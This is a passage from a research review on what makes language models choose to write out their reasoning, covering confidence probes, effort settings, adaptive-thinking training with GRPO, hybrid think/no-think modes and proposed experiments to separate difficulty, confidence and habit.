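Familiarity with a subject could produce such a mistake. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), eight models rated their confidence when shown a document that contradicted the right answer. They typically gave 5 out of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure facts, confidence correlated at only 0.13 with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. A model that overrates its answers about familiar subjects would both state high confidence in those answers and stand by them.

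Kumaran found a similar gap in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on four benchmarks that ranged from factual recall to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of 0.16. The residual analysis is weaker here because output probabilities were available for only seven combinations and are a poor measure of evidence once a model has reasoned to an answer. The models also had their own reasoning in context when they stated their confidence and when they made the decision, so it could have influenced both.

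Probes suggest that the shared signal appears mostly once the model has answered. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, although the prompt had not yet mentioned a decision. A similar probe for correctness scored 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the decision probe scored only 0.68. Kumaran also found that steering along the part of stated confidence unrelated to output probability changed how often the model abstained.

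This is the most direct evidence so far for a commitment signal. It establishes that models have an internal state that predicts whether they will stand by an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. But the state appears mostly after the answer, and a "need to answer" would have to act before it, so the evidence does not establish that the state makes a model answer sooner or write less.

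### How reasoning changes confidence

Confidence also changes as a model reasons. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) controlled how long R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned about 270 questions. They cut its reasoning off at a set limit, or added "Wait," if it was about to end early. Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 0.56. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised the score to 0.80. Confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

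Confidence became more informative even where accuracy hardly changed. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but the score for stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. In the composer example, the model would not find the right year by listing several plausible ones, but the list could reveal that it doesn't know. Reasoning may therefore be useful for deciding whether to abstain even when its necessity, measured by accuracy, is close to zero.

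Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal estimate of uncertainty that it can report without first exploring possible answers. However, their own comparison suggests that the model's output probabilities contained information about its uncertainty before any reasoning, although its stated confidence did not reflect it. They sampled ten answers without reasoning, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. This measure scored 0.88.

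Reasoning also does not always change stated confidence. The forecasting model gave nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

Training on reasoning has mixed effects. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a distilled reasoning model of the same size. On competition mathematics, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 75 points for the conventional model and 24 for the distilled one. But on two sets of factual questions, the conventional model declined to answer 2,492 times and the distilled model 76 times, and almost all of the distilled model's extra answers were wrong.

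Longer reasoning can make confidence more accurate, but the longest chains usually end with lower confidence. Zeng and colleagues found that on science questions, both stated confidence and accuracy fell as chains got longer, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1. These findings are compatible because confidence becomes more accurate if it drops mainly for wrong answers. Question difficulty probably also explains part of why confidence and accuracy fall with length.

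A model's confidence after a short chain of reasoning can be far too high when a problem has several solutions. For example, someone might ask a model for every set of numbers from 1 to 5 that adds up to 5. The answers are {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. If the model finds only the first two and reports 95% confidence that the list is complete, it has found 67% of the solutions and is overconfident by 28 points.

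In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems of this kind and on larger timetabling problems. With short chains of thought, the average difference between confidence and the share of solutions found was more than 78 points in all three model families. With long chains it was smaller, but still more than 56 points in the open models. The short and long chains usually came from different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so other differences between the models could also explain the smaller gap. However, adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a model's first answer also helped it find more solutions.

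Output probabilities can become a less reliable guide to whether an answer is right after a model reasons. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that in models that handle both images and text, reasoning raised the probability of the final answer whether or not it was right. The paper attributes this to the reasoning gradually converging on a conclusion, which makes the matching answer more probable before the model gives it. Whether reasoning makes confidence a better guide to correctness therefore depends partly on how researchers measure confidence.

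### Which comes first

Suppose a model writes 12,000 tokens and then states 60% confidence. Its confidence may have been low from the start, which led it to write more. Or its confidence may have started high and fallen as it reached several conflicting answers while writing. The length and final confidence would be the same in both cases, so a correlation between them can't show which caused the other.

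Experiments suggest that confidence and the length of reasoning affect each other. Cheng and colleagues found that models wrote more when steered towards low confidence. Podolak and Verma made a model write more, and its confidence in wrong answers fell. The extra length may not explain the whole drop, because the "Wait," that they added to lengthen the reasoning is itself an expression of doubt.

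Written doubt can change what a model writes next. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, took failed attempts at mathematics problems by two Qwen3 base models and cut them off at several points. The models then continued either directly from the cut or after a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrase led to the right answer in about 15% of cases, although it did not identify the mistake. When the cut came 90% of the way through, models that continued without a phrase almost never recovered. The experiment used only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often the same phrase would turn a correct attempt into a wrong one.

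Models' doubts about their reasoning are often misplaced. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where four reasoning models questioned an earlier step without any visible error. On average, only 24% of these doubts occurred in reasoning chains that had gone wrong.

Kim and colleagues argue that uncertainty can affect later reasoning only after the model has written it down. The steering results count against a strict version of this claim, because changing the internal signal changes whether the model writes "Wait". A more plausible account is a loop in which low confidence makes the model write a doubt, the doubt leads to another check, and the result raises or lowers confidence before the model next decides whether to stop.

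The switching experiments avoid part of this problem because they measure confidence before the long reasoning begins. But the researchers applied the threshold themselves, so the results show how well confidence could guide the choice to reason, not whether a model makes that choice in the same way.

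## How training and product settings decide when models reason

AI companies now train models to choose when to reason. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude judges how complex each request is and thinks first if that is likely to help. It may answer a simple factual question without a thinking block, but it reasons before answering a multi-step mathematics problem. Customers can also set one of five effort levels, from "low" to "max". Anthropic describes this setting as soft guidance, and no level guarantees a thinking block. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic wrote that Claude always thinks at the two highest levels.

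OpenAI similarly says that its effort setting guides how much a model thinks, and that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks and more on complex ones. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide to the older Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, most models also adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request unless the customer specifies otherwise.

Several of the most capable models no longer let customers switch reasoning off, as Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explain:

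| Model | Can customers switch thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at "high" effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not completely |

For the Claude models, "no" means that customers can't turn thinking off, although the model may still skip it on a simple request. Outside researchers therefore can't run some of the earlier experiments on these models. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that supply the opening of its reply, so outsiders can't force an answer that way to measure how much the model needs written reasoning. They can count its thinking tokens but can read only a summary of the thinking.

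The companies describe how they intend their models to behave, but they don't identify the internal signal that triggers thinking. "Complexity" could mean how hard the task itself is, how confident the model is, or just how the request looks. Google's example of an easy task is "Where was DeepMind founded?" and its example of a hard one is an AIME problem, but these also differ in subject, length and number of steps. None of the guides mentions a hard question on which reasoning would not help, such as what year an obscure composer was born.

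Anthropic notes that Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. Later requests may be simpler, or something other than complexity may affect how much Claude thinks.

### How an effort setting gets its meaning

A label such as "high effort" works reliably only if training has connected it to a certain amount of reasoning. OpenAI has not published how it does this, but Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, reviews what the developers of open-weight models have disclosed. For a model called Inkling, the developers put a number between 0 and 1 in the instructions before each training problem and charged the model for every token it wrote. The higher the number, the lower the charge. They have not released the formula, but it was probably something like

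reward = correctness − cost per token × number of tokens

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time with 500 tokens and 90% of the time with 3,000 tokens. Its average reward depends on the cost of a token:

| Cost per token | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.80 − 0.005 = 0.795 | 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87 |
| 0.0001 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

Training favours shorter reasoning when the penalty on length is higher, even if the problem and the model's ability stay the same.

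Kimi K3's developers used token budgets instead. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response normally received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response that exceeded its budget received −1. They trained a separate version of the model for each of three effort levels in each of three domains, then combined the nine versions into one.

Under this rule, running over the budget is worse than answering wrongly. I expect it to teach a model to answer before the budget runs out even when unsure, which is how the supposed commitment signal would behave. Raschka does not report a test of this.

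### Training the choice to think

In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to choose whether to reason in a thinking block before answering. Each reply begins with a label, "think" or "no-think". After "no-think", the model leaves the thinking block empty and goes straight to its visible answer.

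The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 600,000 examples each of replies with and without reasoning. This taught the models to write both kinds of reply but not when to use them. The larger model chose "no-think" for 45% of MATH500 problems and for 43% of the much harder problems in AIME 2024.

The models learned the choice in a second stage, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the training method, GRPO, compares the attempts with each other:

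advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes everything in an attempt more likely in future, including its label, and a negative one makes it less likely.

An obvious way to encourage short replies is to pay more for them, for example 1.5 for a short correct answer and 1 for a long one. But suppose all eight attempts are correct and six are short. The average reward is

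(6 × 1.5 + 2 × 1) ÷ 8 = 1.375

The two long attempts earn less than this, so training discourages them even though they are correct. The next set of attempts then contains even fewer examples of thinking, and the model can end up never thinking, even on hard problems. Without a bonus for short replies, the model may instead learn to think every time, because thinking usually makes a correct answer more likely.

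Xu and colleagues instead calculate the advantages from correctness alone, and then add a small bonus to the short correct attempts. With a bonus of 0.1, for example:

- If all eight attempts are correct, every advantage is 0 before the bonus and the short attempts rise to 0.1. "No-think" becomes more likely.
- If all four thinking attempts are correct but only two of the four no-think attempts are, each correct attempt gets 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The thinking attempts average 0.58, and the no-think attempts average about −0.53 even with the bonus. "Think" becomes more likely.

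The model therefore learns to think on problems where thinking raises its accuracy by more than a small margin. This is close to rewarding it for recognising when it needs to think. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the advantages are all zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages thinking on that problem. The model's behaviour on such problems then depends on what it has learned from the others.

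A second problem is that GRPO divides each token's influence by the length of the attempt, so the label on a 20,000-token attempt counts a fortieth as much as the label on a 500-token one. Xu and colleagues reduced this 40-fold difference to about fourfold and gave the label ten times its normal weight. Without the extra weight, the balance between the two modes hardly changed during training, but with too much, the model began to think on problems it could have solved without thinking.

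The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "no-think" before reinforcement learning | 45.2% | 42.5% | 40.4% |
| Chose "no-think" afterwards | 77.6% | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 92.4% | 69.2% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy of a model that always thinks | 90.6% | 65.6% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy of a model that never thinks | 75.1% | 25.5% | 20.2% |
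| Tokens written by a model that never thinks | 1,890 | 10,464 | 9,921 |

In the last row, a model that always left its thinking block empty still wrote about 1,900 tokens per MATH500 problem and about 10,000 per AIME problem, far more than an answer needs. This changes what the 77.6% means, because the trained model was mostly choosing between a longer and a shorter way of writing out its reasoning. It probably answered very few of these problems immediately.

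### Confidence or the look of the problem

The reward depends on whether the chosen mode works, not on how the model chose it. A model could learn to think when it has little confidence in a quick solution, or when a problem resembles those on which thinking has helped before. On ordinary training problems, the two rules would usually lead to the same choice and the same reward.

AIME problems often define a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms and ask for *m* + *n*. A model could learn to think whenever it sees this wording. It would then think about "Write 0.75 as *m*/*n* in lowest terms and find *m* + *n*", even though the problem takes almost no work. It might also answer "Is 10,403 prime?" without thinking, because the question is short and plain.

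The label comes first, so the model must choose before working anything out. It could still use an early estimate of its chance of success, since David's probe could partly predict success after four tokens of reasoning. But information about the problem's wording is also available at that point.

Some of the results fit both a rule based on confidence and a rule based on wording. The 1.5-billion-parameter model thought on 30% of MATH500 problems and the larger model on 22%, as we would expect if the weaker model was less confident. But we would also expect this if the models relied on wording, because each learned from its own successes and failures, and the weaker model would have learned to think more often.

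The trained model also chose when to think on GPQA, a set of science questions, although its training was mainly on mathematics. It chose "no-think" for 31% of the questions and was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a model that always thinks. It had evidently learned more than the typical wording of mathematics competitions, but it may have treated long technical questions in any subject as hard.

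### Reasoning in no-think mode

Hybrid models such as Qwen3 let the user turn thinking on or off. Raschka explains that switching it off inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and the model continues from there. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that this does not stop the reasoning. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 11,395 with thinking on and 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 24% with thinking off and 63% with it on.

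With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B still wrote out much of its working but dropped most of the visible second-guessing. Across its MATH500 replies, it used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 83,703 times with thinking on and 646 times with it off.

Wang and colleagues treat reasoning in the visible reply as a failure of control, but the prompt in their published example begins "Please reason step by step", so a model that does this is following the user's request. They also describe Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as working without reasoning because it never wrote "wait". But it averaged 703 tokens on MATH500, so it was presumably writing out its working too.

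Their training experiments are better evidence that habits carry over from one mode to the other. They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on no-think examples only, and another on a mixture of think and no-think examples. In no-think mode on MATH500, the first copy wrote 430 tokens per problem and got 53% right, while the second wrote 2,971 tokens and got 77% right. Both copies had the same problems, so the thinking examples must have changed how the second copy behaved with thinking off. The second copy wrote only 854 tokens on the harder AIME problems, so difficulty does not explain the length of its MATH500 replies.

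No-think replies also became shorter with more training data, a larger share of no-think examples, and different questions for the two modes. With 20,000 examples, training in two phases, first on thinking examples alone and then on both kinds, cut no-think replies from 2,214 to 870 tokens on MATH500 and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME 2024.

The final recipe combined two-phase training with more data. Wang and colleagues report that it shortened no-think replies without reducing accuracy, which is true on MATH500 but not on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU:

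| No-think mode | Ordinary mixture | Final recipe |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, tokens | 1,086 | 586 |
| MATH500, accuracy | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| MMLU science and mathematics, tokens | 2,014 | 957 |
| MMLU science and mathematics, accuracy | 81.0% | 60.6% |

On MMLU, the recipe removed about half of the text and 20 points of accuracy, so much of that reasoning had probably been useful.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

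Training could change when a model reasons or teach it new ways to reason. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these effects by comparing nine reasoning models with the base models they were trained from.

They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, according to the activations behind them. The categories correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they trained a steering direction that makes the base model produce that kind of step. They then combined the two models:

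1. Both models predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the base model writes it.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the researchers steer the base model in that direction before it writes.

They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

gap recovered = (combined − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on MATH500, this was

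(81.8 − 61.1) ÷ (95.8 − 61.1) ≈ 60%

The average was 76% for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, although the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. The average for the four distilled models was about 8%. The paper's own figure of 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

Three of the reasoning models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so they give the fairest comparison:

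| Gap recovered | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B (both) | 29% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also teaches new kinds. Their controls support the first claim. In the two pairs they checked, choosing the category at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random steering directions made the base model worse.

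The evidence that timing matters is less clear. Steering at random points removed the whole benefit in the smaller pair, but the 32-billion-parameter pair still recovered 28%. The combined model also gets continuous help, since the reasoning model marks every point where its output would have differed. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models may only mean that the method failed to find the right directions for them.

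The "when" in the paper's title refers to when a model checks or backtracks during its reasoning, not to whether it writes out its reasoning at all. Still, the result suggests that a model can have an ability long before it uses it at the right moments, and that training can change how the model uses the ability more than it changes the ability itself.

Training may also help to explain why, among the models Cheng and colleagues studied, internal confidence predicted stopping only in those trained with reinforcement learning. When a model is rewarded for its own correct answers, it can learn to stop based on its own confidence. A distilled model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's text learns to stop where DeepSeek-R1 would have stopped, regardless of its own confidence.

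### Moving the threshold

Anthropic writes that instructions to Claude can shift its "thinking threshold", and training can shift how the model responds to those instructions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually keeps Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Claude Fable 5.2 is the more capable model, so greater difficulty with the tasks probably doesn't explain why it thinks more.

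Unlike comparisons between questions, comparisons like this keep the task the same while the training changes, and the amount of writing changes with the training. Xu and colleagues could also make their model think more or less often by adjusting how strongly long attempts counted in training. The threshold for writing therefore depends on training as well as the task.

However, these comparisons don't show what the model measures against the threshold. Training can also change the model's confidence. Reinforcement learning made Xu and colleagues' model both more accurate and more selective, so it may have skipped thinking on easy problems partly because it had become more confident in its answers.

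## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Hard problems usually take more steps than easy ones, leave models less confident, and are probably rarer in the training data. If a model writes more on hard problems, any of these differences could be the reason.

GPT-OSS-20B reasons at greater length on problems that students find hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured this on about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition and concluded that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failing. But the model also wrote less on problems it solved more often, and the researchers did not vary either kind of difficulty while holding the other constant.

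Suppose that difficulty affects length only by lowering confidence. If difficulty correlates with confidence at −0.7, and confidence with length at −0.6, then difficulty will correlate with length at

(−0.7) × (−0.6) = 0.42

even though it has no effect of its own. Adjusting for confidence would remove this correlation only if researchers could measure confidence perfectly. If half of the variation in their confidence score were noise, a correlation of about 0.27 would remain, and it would look like a separate effect of difficulty.

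Experiments can avoid this problem by changing one factor and holding the others constant. Researchers have run parts of the five experiments below, but apparently none in full. All but the fourth measure how often a model writes out its reasoning when asked for the answer alone. The fourth measures whether models follow a suggestion and disclose its influence.

| Experiment | Control | If difficulty drives writing | If confidence or commitment does | If habit or format does |
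|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross difficulty with confidence | Same wording and type of problem | More reasoning on hard questions, at equal confidence | More reasoning when unsure, at equal difficulty | Similar rates in every group |
| Steer confidence on fixed questions | Random directions of the same size | No change | Less reasoning with confidence added, more with it subtracted | No change |
| Change the pressure to answer | Same questions, prompts of equal length | No change | Commitment: less reasoning under pressure. Confidence: no change unless the threshold moves | Change depends on the wording, not the size of the penalty |
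| Cross the need for reasoning with the ease of checking a suggestion | Same question with different suggestions | More disclosure where the question needs reasoning | Less following where a check lowers confidence in the suggestion | Disclosure depends on the kind of suggestion |
| Compare checkpoints of one model | Same questions and prompts | Change only where the error rate changes | Change only where the internal signal changes | Change even where both stay the same |

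### Questions that separate difficulty from confidence

To separate the effects of difficulty and confidence, researchers need hard questions on which the model is wrongly sure and easy ones on which it is wrongly unsure. They could find these by forcing the model to answer each question and recording the probability of that answer. They would then ask for the answer alone and count the replies that contain reasoning.

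One suitable task is to find the smallest prime factor of a five-digit number. The wording stays the same for every number, and most of the numbers are about equally unfamiliar. Asking whether the number is prime would work less well, because Lei and colleagues found that models asked to answer directly almost never reason in writing on yes-or-no questions.

The answers, confidence levels and rates of reasoning in this example are invented:

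| Group | Number | Forced answer and confidence | Replies with reasoning | What the difficulty explanation needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sure | 10,405 (divisible by 5) | 5, 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Easy, unsure | 10,401 (divisible by 3) | 3, 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Hard, sure | 10,403 (101 × 103) | 10,403, 95% (wrong) | 15% | 45% |
| Hard, unsure | 11,021 (103 × 107) | 7, 55% (wrong) | 50% | 50% |

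To find the effect of confidence, we compare unsure with sure at each level of difficulty and average the two differences. The effect of difficulty works the same way:

confidence: [(45 − 10) + (50 − 15)] ÷ 2 = 35 points

difficulty: [(15 − 10) + (50 − 45)] ÷ 2 = 5 points

This result would favour the confidence explanation. The difficulty explanation would require a pattern like the one in the last column, where difficulty changes the rate by 35 points and confidence changes it by 5. If habit or prompt format determined whether models verbalise their reasoning, the rates would be similar in all four groups, for example 30% in each.

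An ordinary benchmark would give a misleading picture of the same model. Suppose the model is sure about 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. It would then write out its reasoning on

easy questions: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 45% = 17%

hard questions: 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 50% = 43%

The gap is 26 points, although difficulty adds only 5 points when confidence is equal.

Measuring an effect as small as 5 points takes many questions. With 100 questions in each group, the 95% interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate, so we could not rule out zero. With 500 in each group, it would extend about 4 points either side.

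The harder prime-factor questions also need written reasoning more, so an apparent effect of difficulty might be an effect of that need. Adding hard recall questions, such as an obscure composer's birth year, would help separate the two.

This experiment is still a proposal. Ariel and colleagues measured difficulty and spontaneous reasoning but not confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but studied abstention. Some of the questions could come from the competition problems used by Lugoloobi and colleagues, who trained a probe to predict how hard each problem was for GPT-OSS-20B. The probe's predictions correlated with human difficulty at about 0.65 when the model used low reasoning effort and 0.45 when it used high effort, so many problems should be hard for students but not for the model, or the reverse.

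### Steering a model that could answer at once

In the steering experiment, researchers would ask a model for only the answer and change its confidence at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything. If low confidence makes a model reason in writing, lowering it should produce more replies with reasoning, perhaps even for a question as easy as 2 plus 3.

Cheng and colleagues steered models that had already begun to reason, and Kumaran and colleagues steered a model that had no opportunity to reason, so neither study shows whether confidence affects how likely a model is to start reasoning.

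The same experiment could test for a separate commitment signal. Cheng and colleagues' confidence and commitment directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layer where steering confidence changed backtracking most. Researchers could therefore steer along one direction while barely moving along the other. Strengthening a commitment signal should make reasoning rarer without making the model more confident. Researchers would have to rebuild the directions for this experiment, because the originals came from activations after the model had proposed an answer.

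Random directions are a necessary control because adding any large vector to the activations can change what a model writes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. At one steering strength, a random direction reduced such events by 6.6 points. Compared with that random direction, steering towards social events added 23.7 points and steering away removed 17.8. Compared with no steering, the effects were

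towards: 23.7 − 6.6 = 17.1 points

away: −17.8 − 6.6 = −24.4 points

Steering towards social events therefore looks stronger by one comparison and weaker by the other.

A single random direction is also too few, because another might have a different effect. With 19 random directions of the same size, a confidence direction no different from them would have only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect.

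Steering along random directions isn't a sufficient control for showing that an effect is specific to confidence, because other meaningful directions might also lengthen reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that steering against a model's decision about whether to use a tool made it deliberate for longer. The experiment should therefore include directions for properties unrelated to confidence.

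A steering experiment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation it tests. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to change the carry in addition problems given to OLMo-3-7B. For example, removing the carry from the units column in 27 + 35 should change the answer from 62 to 52. Probes could read the carry from the model's activations. But on 64 pairs of problems, one method of swapping activations produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of cases at an early stage of training and 12.5% at the final stage, and another method never produced it. Jia and Mu also found directions that predicted an outcome but could not reliably change it.

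If steering doesn't change how much the model writes, that is evidence against the confidence explanation only when the steering did change the model's confidence. Researchers would need to check this separately, for example by forcing the model to answer and measuring the probability of that answer.

### Pressure to answer

Researchers could try to strengthen a commitment signal without changing the question by forbidding the model to abstain, penalising errors or charging for delay.

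*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) provides a prompt that states how many points the model gets for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one setting, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8. If refusing scores 0, a model that wants the highest score should answer only when its probability of being right, *p*, satisfies

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 8

which means *p* must be above 8/9, or about 89%. In another setting, a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the threshold falls to 1/9, or about 11%.

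The points also determine how much reasoning is worth. Take the question about 10,403, with a 20% chance of being right at once and 95% after reasoning. In the first setting, the expected scores are

answering at once: 0.20 × 1 − 0.80 × 8 = −6.20

answering after reasoning: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55

If the model has to answer, reasoning raises its expected score by 6.75 points. If it may refuse, reasoning adds only 0.55 points, because the model can already score 0 by refusing. A model that weighs these scores should reason more when it has to answer. If a commitment signal controls reasoning instead, the model should reason less when it has to answer, because it should settle on an answer sooner.

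A penalty for delay is less informative, since both accounts predict less reasoning when the penalty is large. The calculation also assumes that the model knows how likely it is to answer correctly, so researchers should choose questions on which its confidence is accurate. They would also need to remove the prompt's instruction to provide reasoning first, because they can't measure spontaneous reasoning while the prompt asks for it.

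Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues ran part of this experiment in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). They compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones, including grade-school mathematics problems that lacked one necessary quantity, and told models to abstain if information was missing. Reasoning models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions, with an estimated 85% probability that they wrote more. These models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Conventional versions of the models showed no clear difference in length.

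This shows that permission to abstain does not reliably make reasoning models stop early. But the models always had that permission, and removing a quantity changes the question, so we can't tell how pressure to answer affects reasoning. Only the human participants faced different stakes, and they took about 13% longer on questions with a high reward than on questions whose instructions did not mention one.

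*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) varies reasoning effort and measures abstention. GPT-5.4 mini had to recognise that a reported bug did not exist and leave the code alone. It did so 61.5% of the time at the lowest effort level and 65.8% at the highest, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of about 7 points in each figure. More reasoning therefore had little effect on abstention, and changing the prompt had a larger one. The experiment did not test the reverse, whether permission to abstain changes how much a model reasons.

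*Late but Valuable* (2026) can help set the deadline for the version of the experiment that penalises delay. Claude Haiku 5.5 returned 99.8% of its answers within 10 seconds at low effort and 91.1% at high effort, so a 10-second deadline would penalise long reasoning, though not heavily. The researchers chose the effort level in that study, whereas here the model would have to decide how much to write.

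### The need to reason and the ease of checking

In the student project on misleading suggestions, the questions that needed reasoning were also the ones on which the model could check the suggestion. Researchers could separate these properties by keeping the question and changing only the suggestion. Suppose the composer in the second question was born in 1748, but the model never learned this:

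| Question | Suggestion that is easy to check | Suggestion that is harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which two primes multiply to 10,403? | 97 and 107 (their product ends in 9) | 97 and 109 (their product also ends in 3) |
| When was the composer of an obscure opera from 1780 born? | 1791 (after the opera) | 1751 |

Finding the factors takes written reasoning, but the model can reject 97 and 107 from their last digits. To reject 97 and 109, it has to multiply them, which gives 10,573. Reasoning can't supply the composer's birth year, but the model can rule out 1791.

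If models resist suggestions because they check them, they should follow easily checked suggestions less often on both questions. If they resist because a question requires reasoning, they should follow suggestions less often on the factor question, whether or not the suggestion is easy to check. The researchers would also record how often models disclose the suggestions they follow, and whether this depends on the question or the suggestion.

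The practical difficulty is collecting enough switches. At the student project's rate of 13 switches in 1,500 attempts on GSM8K, researchers would need about 11,500 attempts to collect 100. Suggestions that are harder to check should produce more switches, and a pilot could find suggestions that models follow often enough.

The logic-puzzle hints that Dhoot and colleagues used would be especially useful because adding conditions steeply increases the need for reasoning while the kind of hint stays the same. Each hint gives conditions on the position of the answer. For example, "at most 3", "at least 2" and "odd" together give the third option, C. Without written reasoning, OLMo-3-32B solved 83% of these puzzles with one condition, 28% with two and 4% with three.

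Dhoot and colleagues did not separately vary how easily the model could check whether the hinted answer was correct. To do that, researchers could attach the same puzzles to questions whose answers are easy to check and to questions whose answers are hard to check. The full experiment has not been run.

### One model at several stages of training

Researchers can test the habit explanation by giving the same questions to successive checkpoints (saved versions) of one model. For each question, they would record the accuracy of forced answers, the model's confidence, and how often it reasons when asked for only the answer. If the model reasons more or less often on questions where its accuracy and confidence have stayed the same, training has probably changed its habits.

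Dalton compared three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 Instruct model on sums of 2-, 4- and 6-digit numbers. The checkpoints followed training on example responses, training on preferred responses, and reinforcement learning, in that order. Asking the model to reason step by step made no significant difference to accuracy at the first two checkpoints and raised it by 6.2 points at the third. But this gain was not significantly larger than the gain at the first checkpoint, so it is weak evidence that the effect of asking changed.

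The set of problems also differed between checkpoints. Dalton kept only problems on which both replies finished within 2,048 tokens, which left 383 for the first checkpoint and 291 for the last. The last checkpoint sometimes failed to stop writing, so its remaining problems may have been easier for it.

Dalton then had each checkpoint answer using reasoning that another checkpoint had written. Given the same text, all three checkpoints were about equally accurate, and all were most accurate with text from the last checkpoint. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the reasoning the model wrote more than its ability to use it. How often a model reasons without being asked is a separate question.

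Dhoot and colleagues' experiment with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 shows why two checkpoints are not enough. The table gives how often each checkpoint followed a simple hint, after subtracting how often it chose the same option with no hint:

| Stage of OLMo-3 | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example responses | 30% | 19% |
| After training on preferred responses | 9% | 11% |
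| After reinforcement learning | 19% | 7% |

Reasoning made the model follow hints less at the first and last stages, but not in between. Comparing only the first and last stages would not have revealed this difference.

The checkpoint from before any of this training is harder to include. It gave a usable answer only about 55% of the time until Dhoot and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, which raised the figure to over 99%. But examples can also change whether a model reasons. Ariel and colleagues nearly stopped spontaneous reasoning by putting five answer-only examples in the prompt. The prompt must therefore stay the same at every checkpoint, even if that means leaving out the earliest one.

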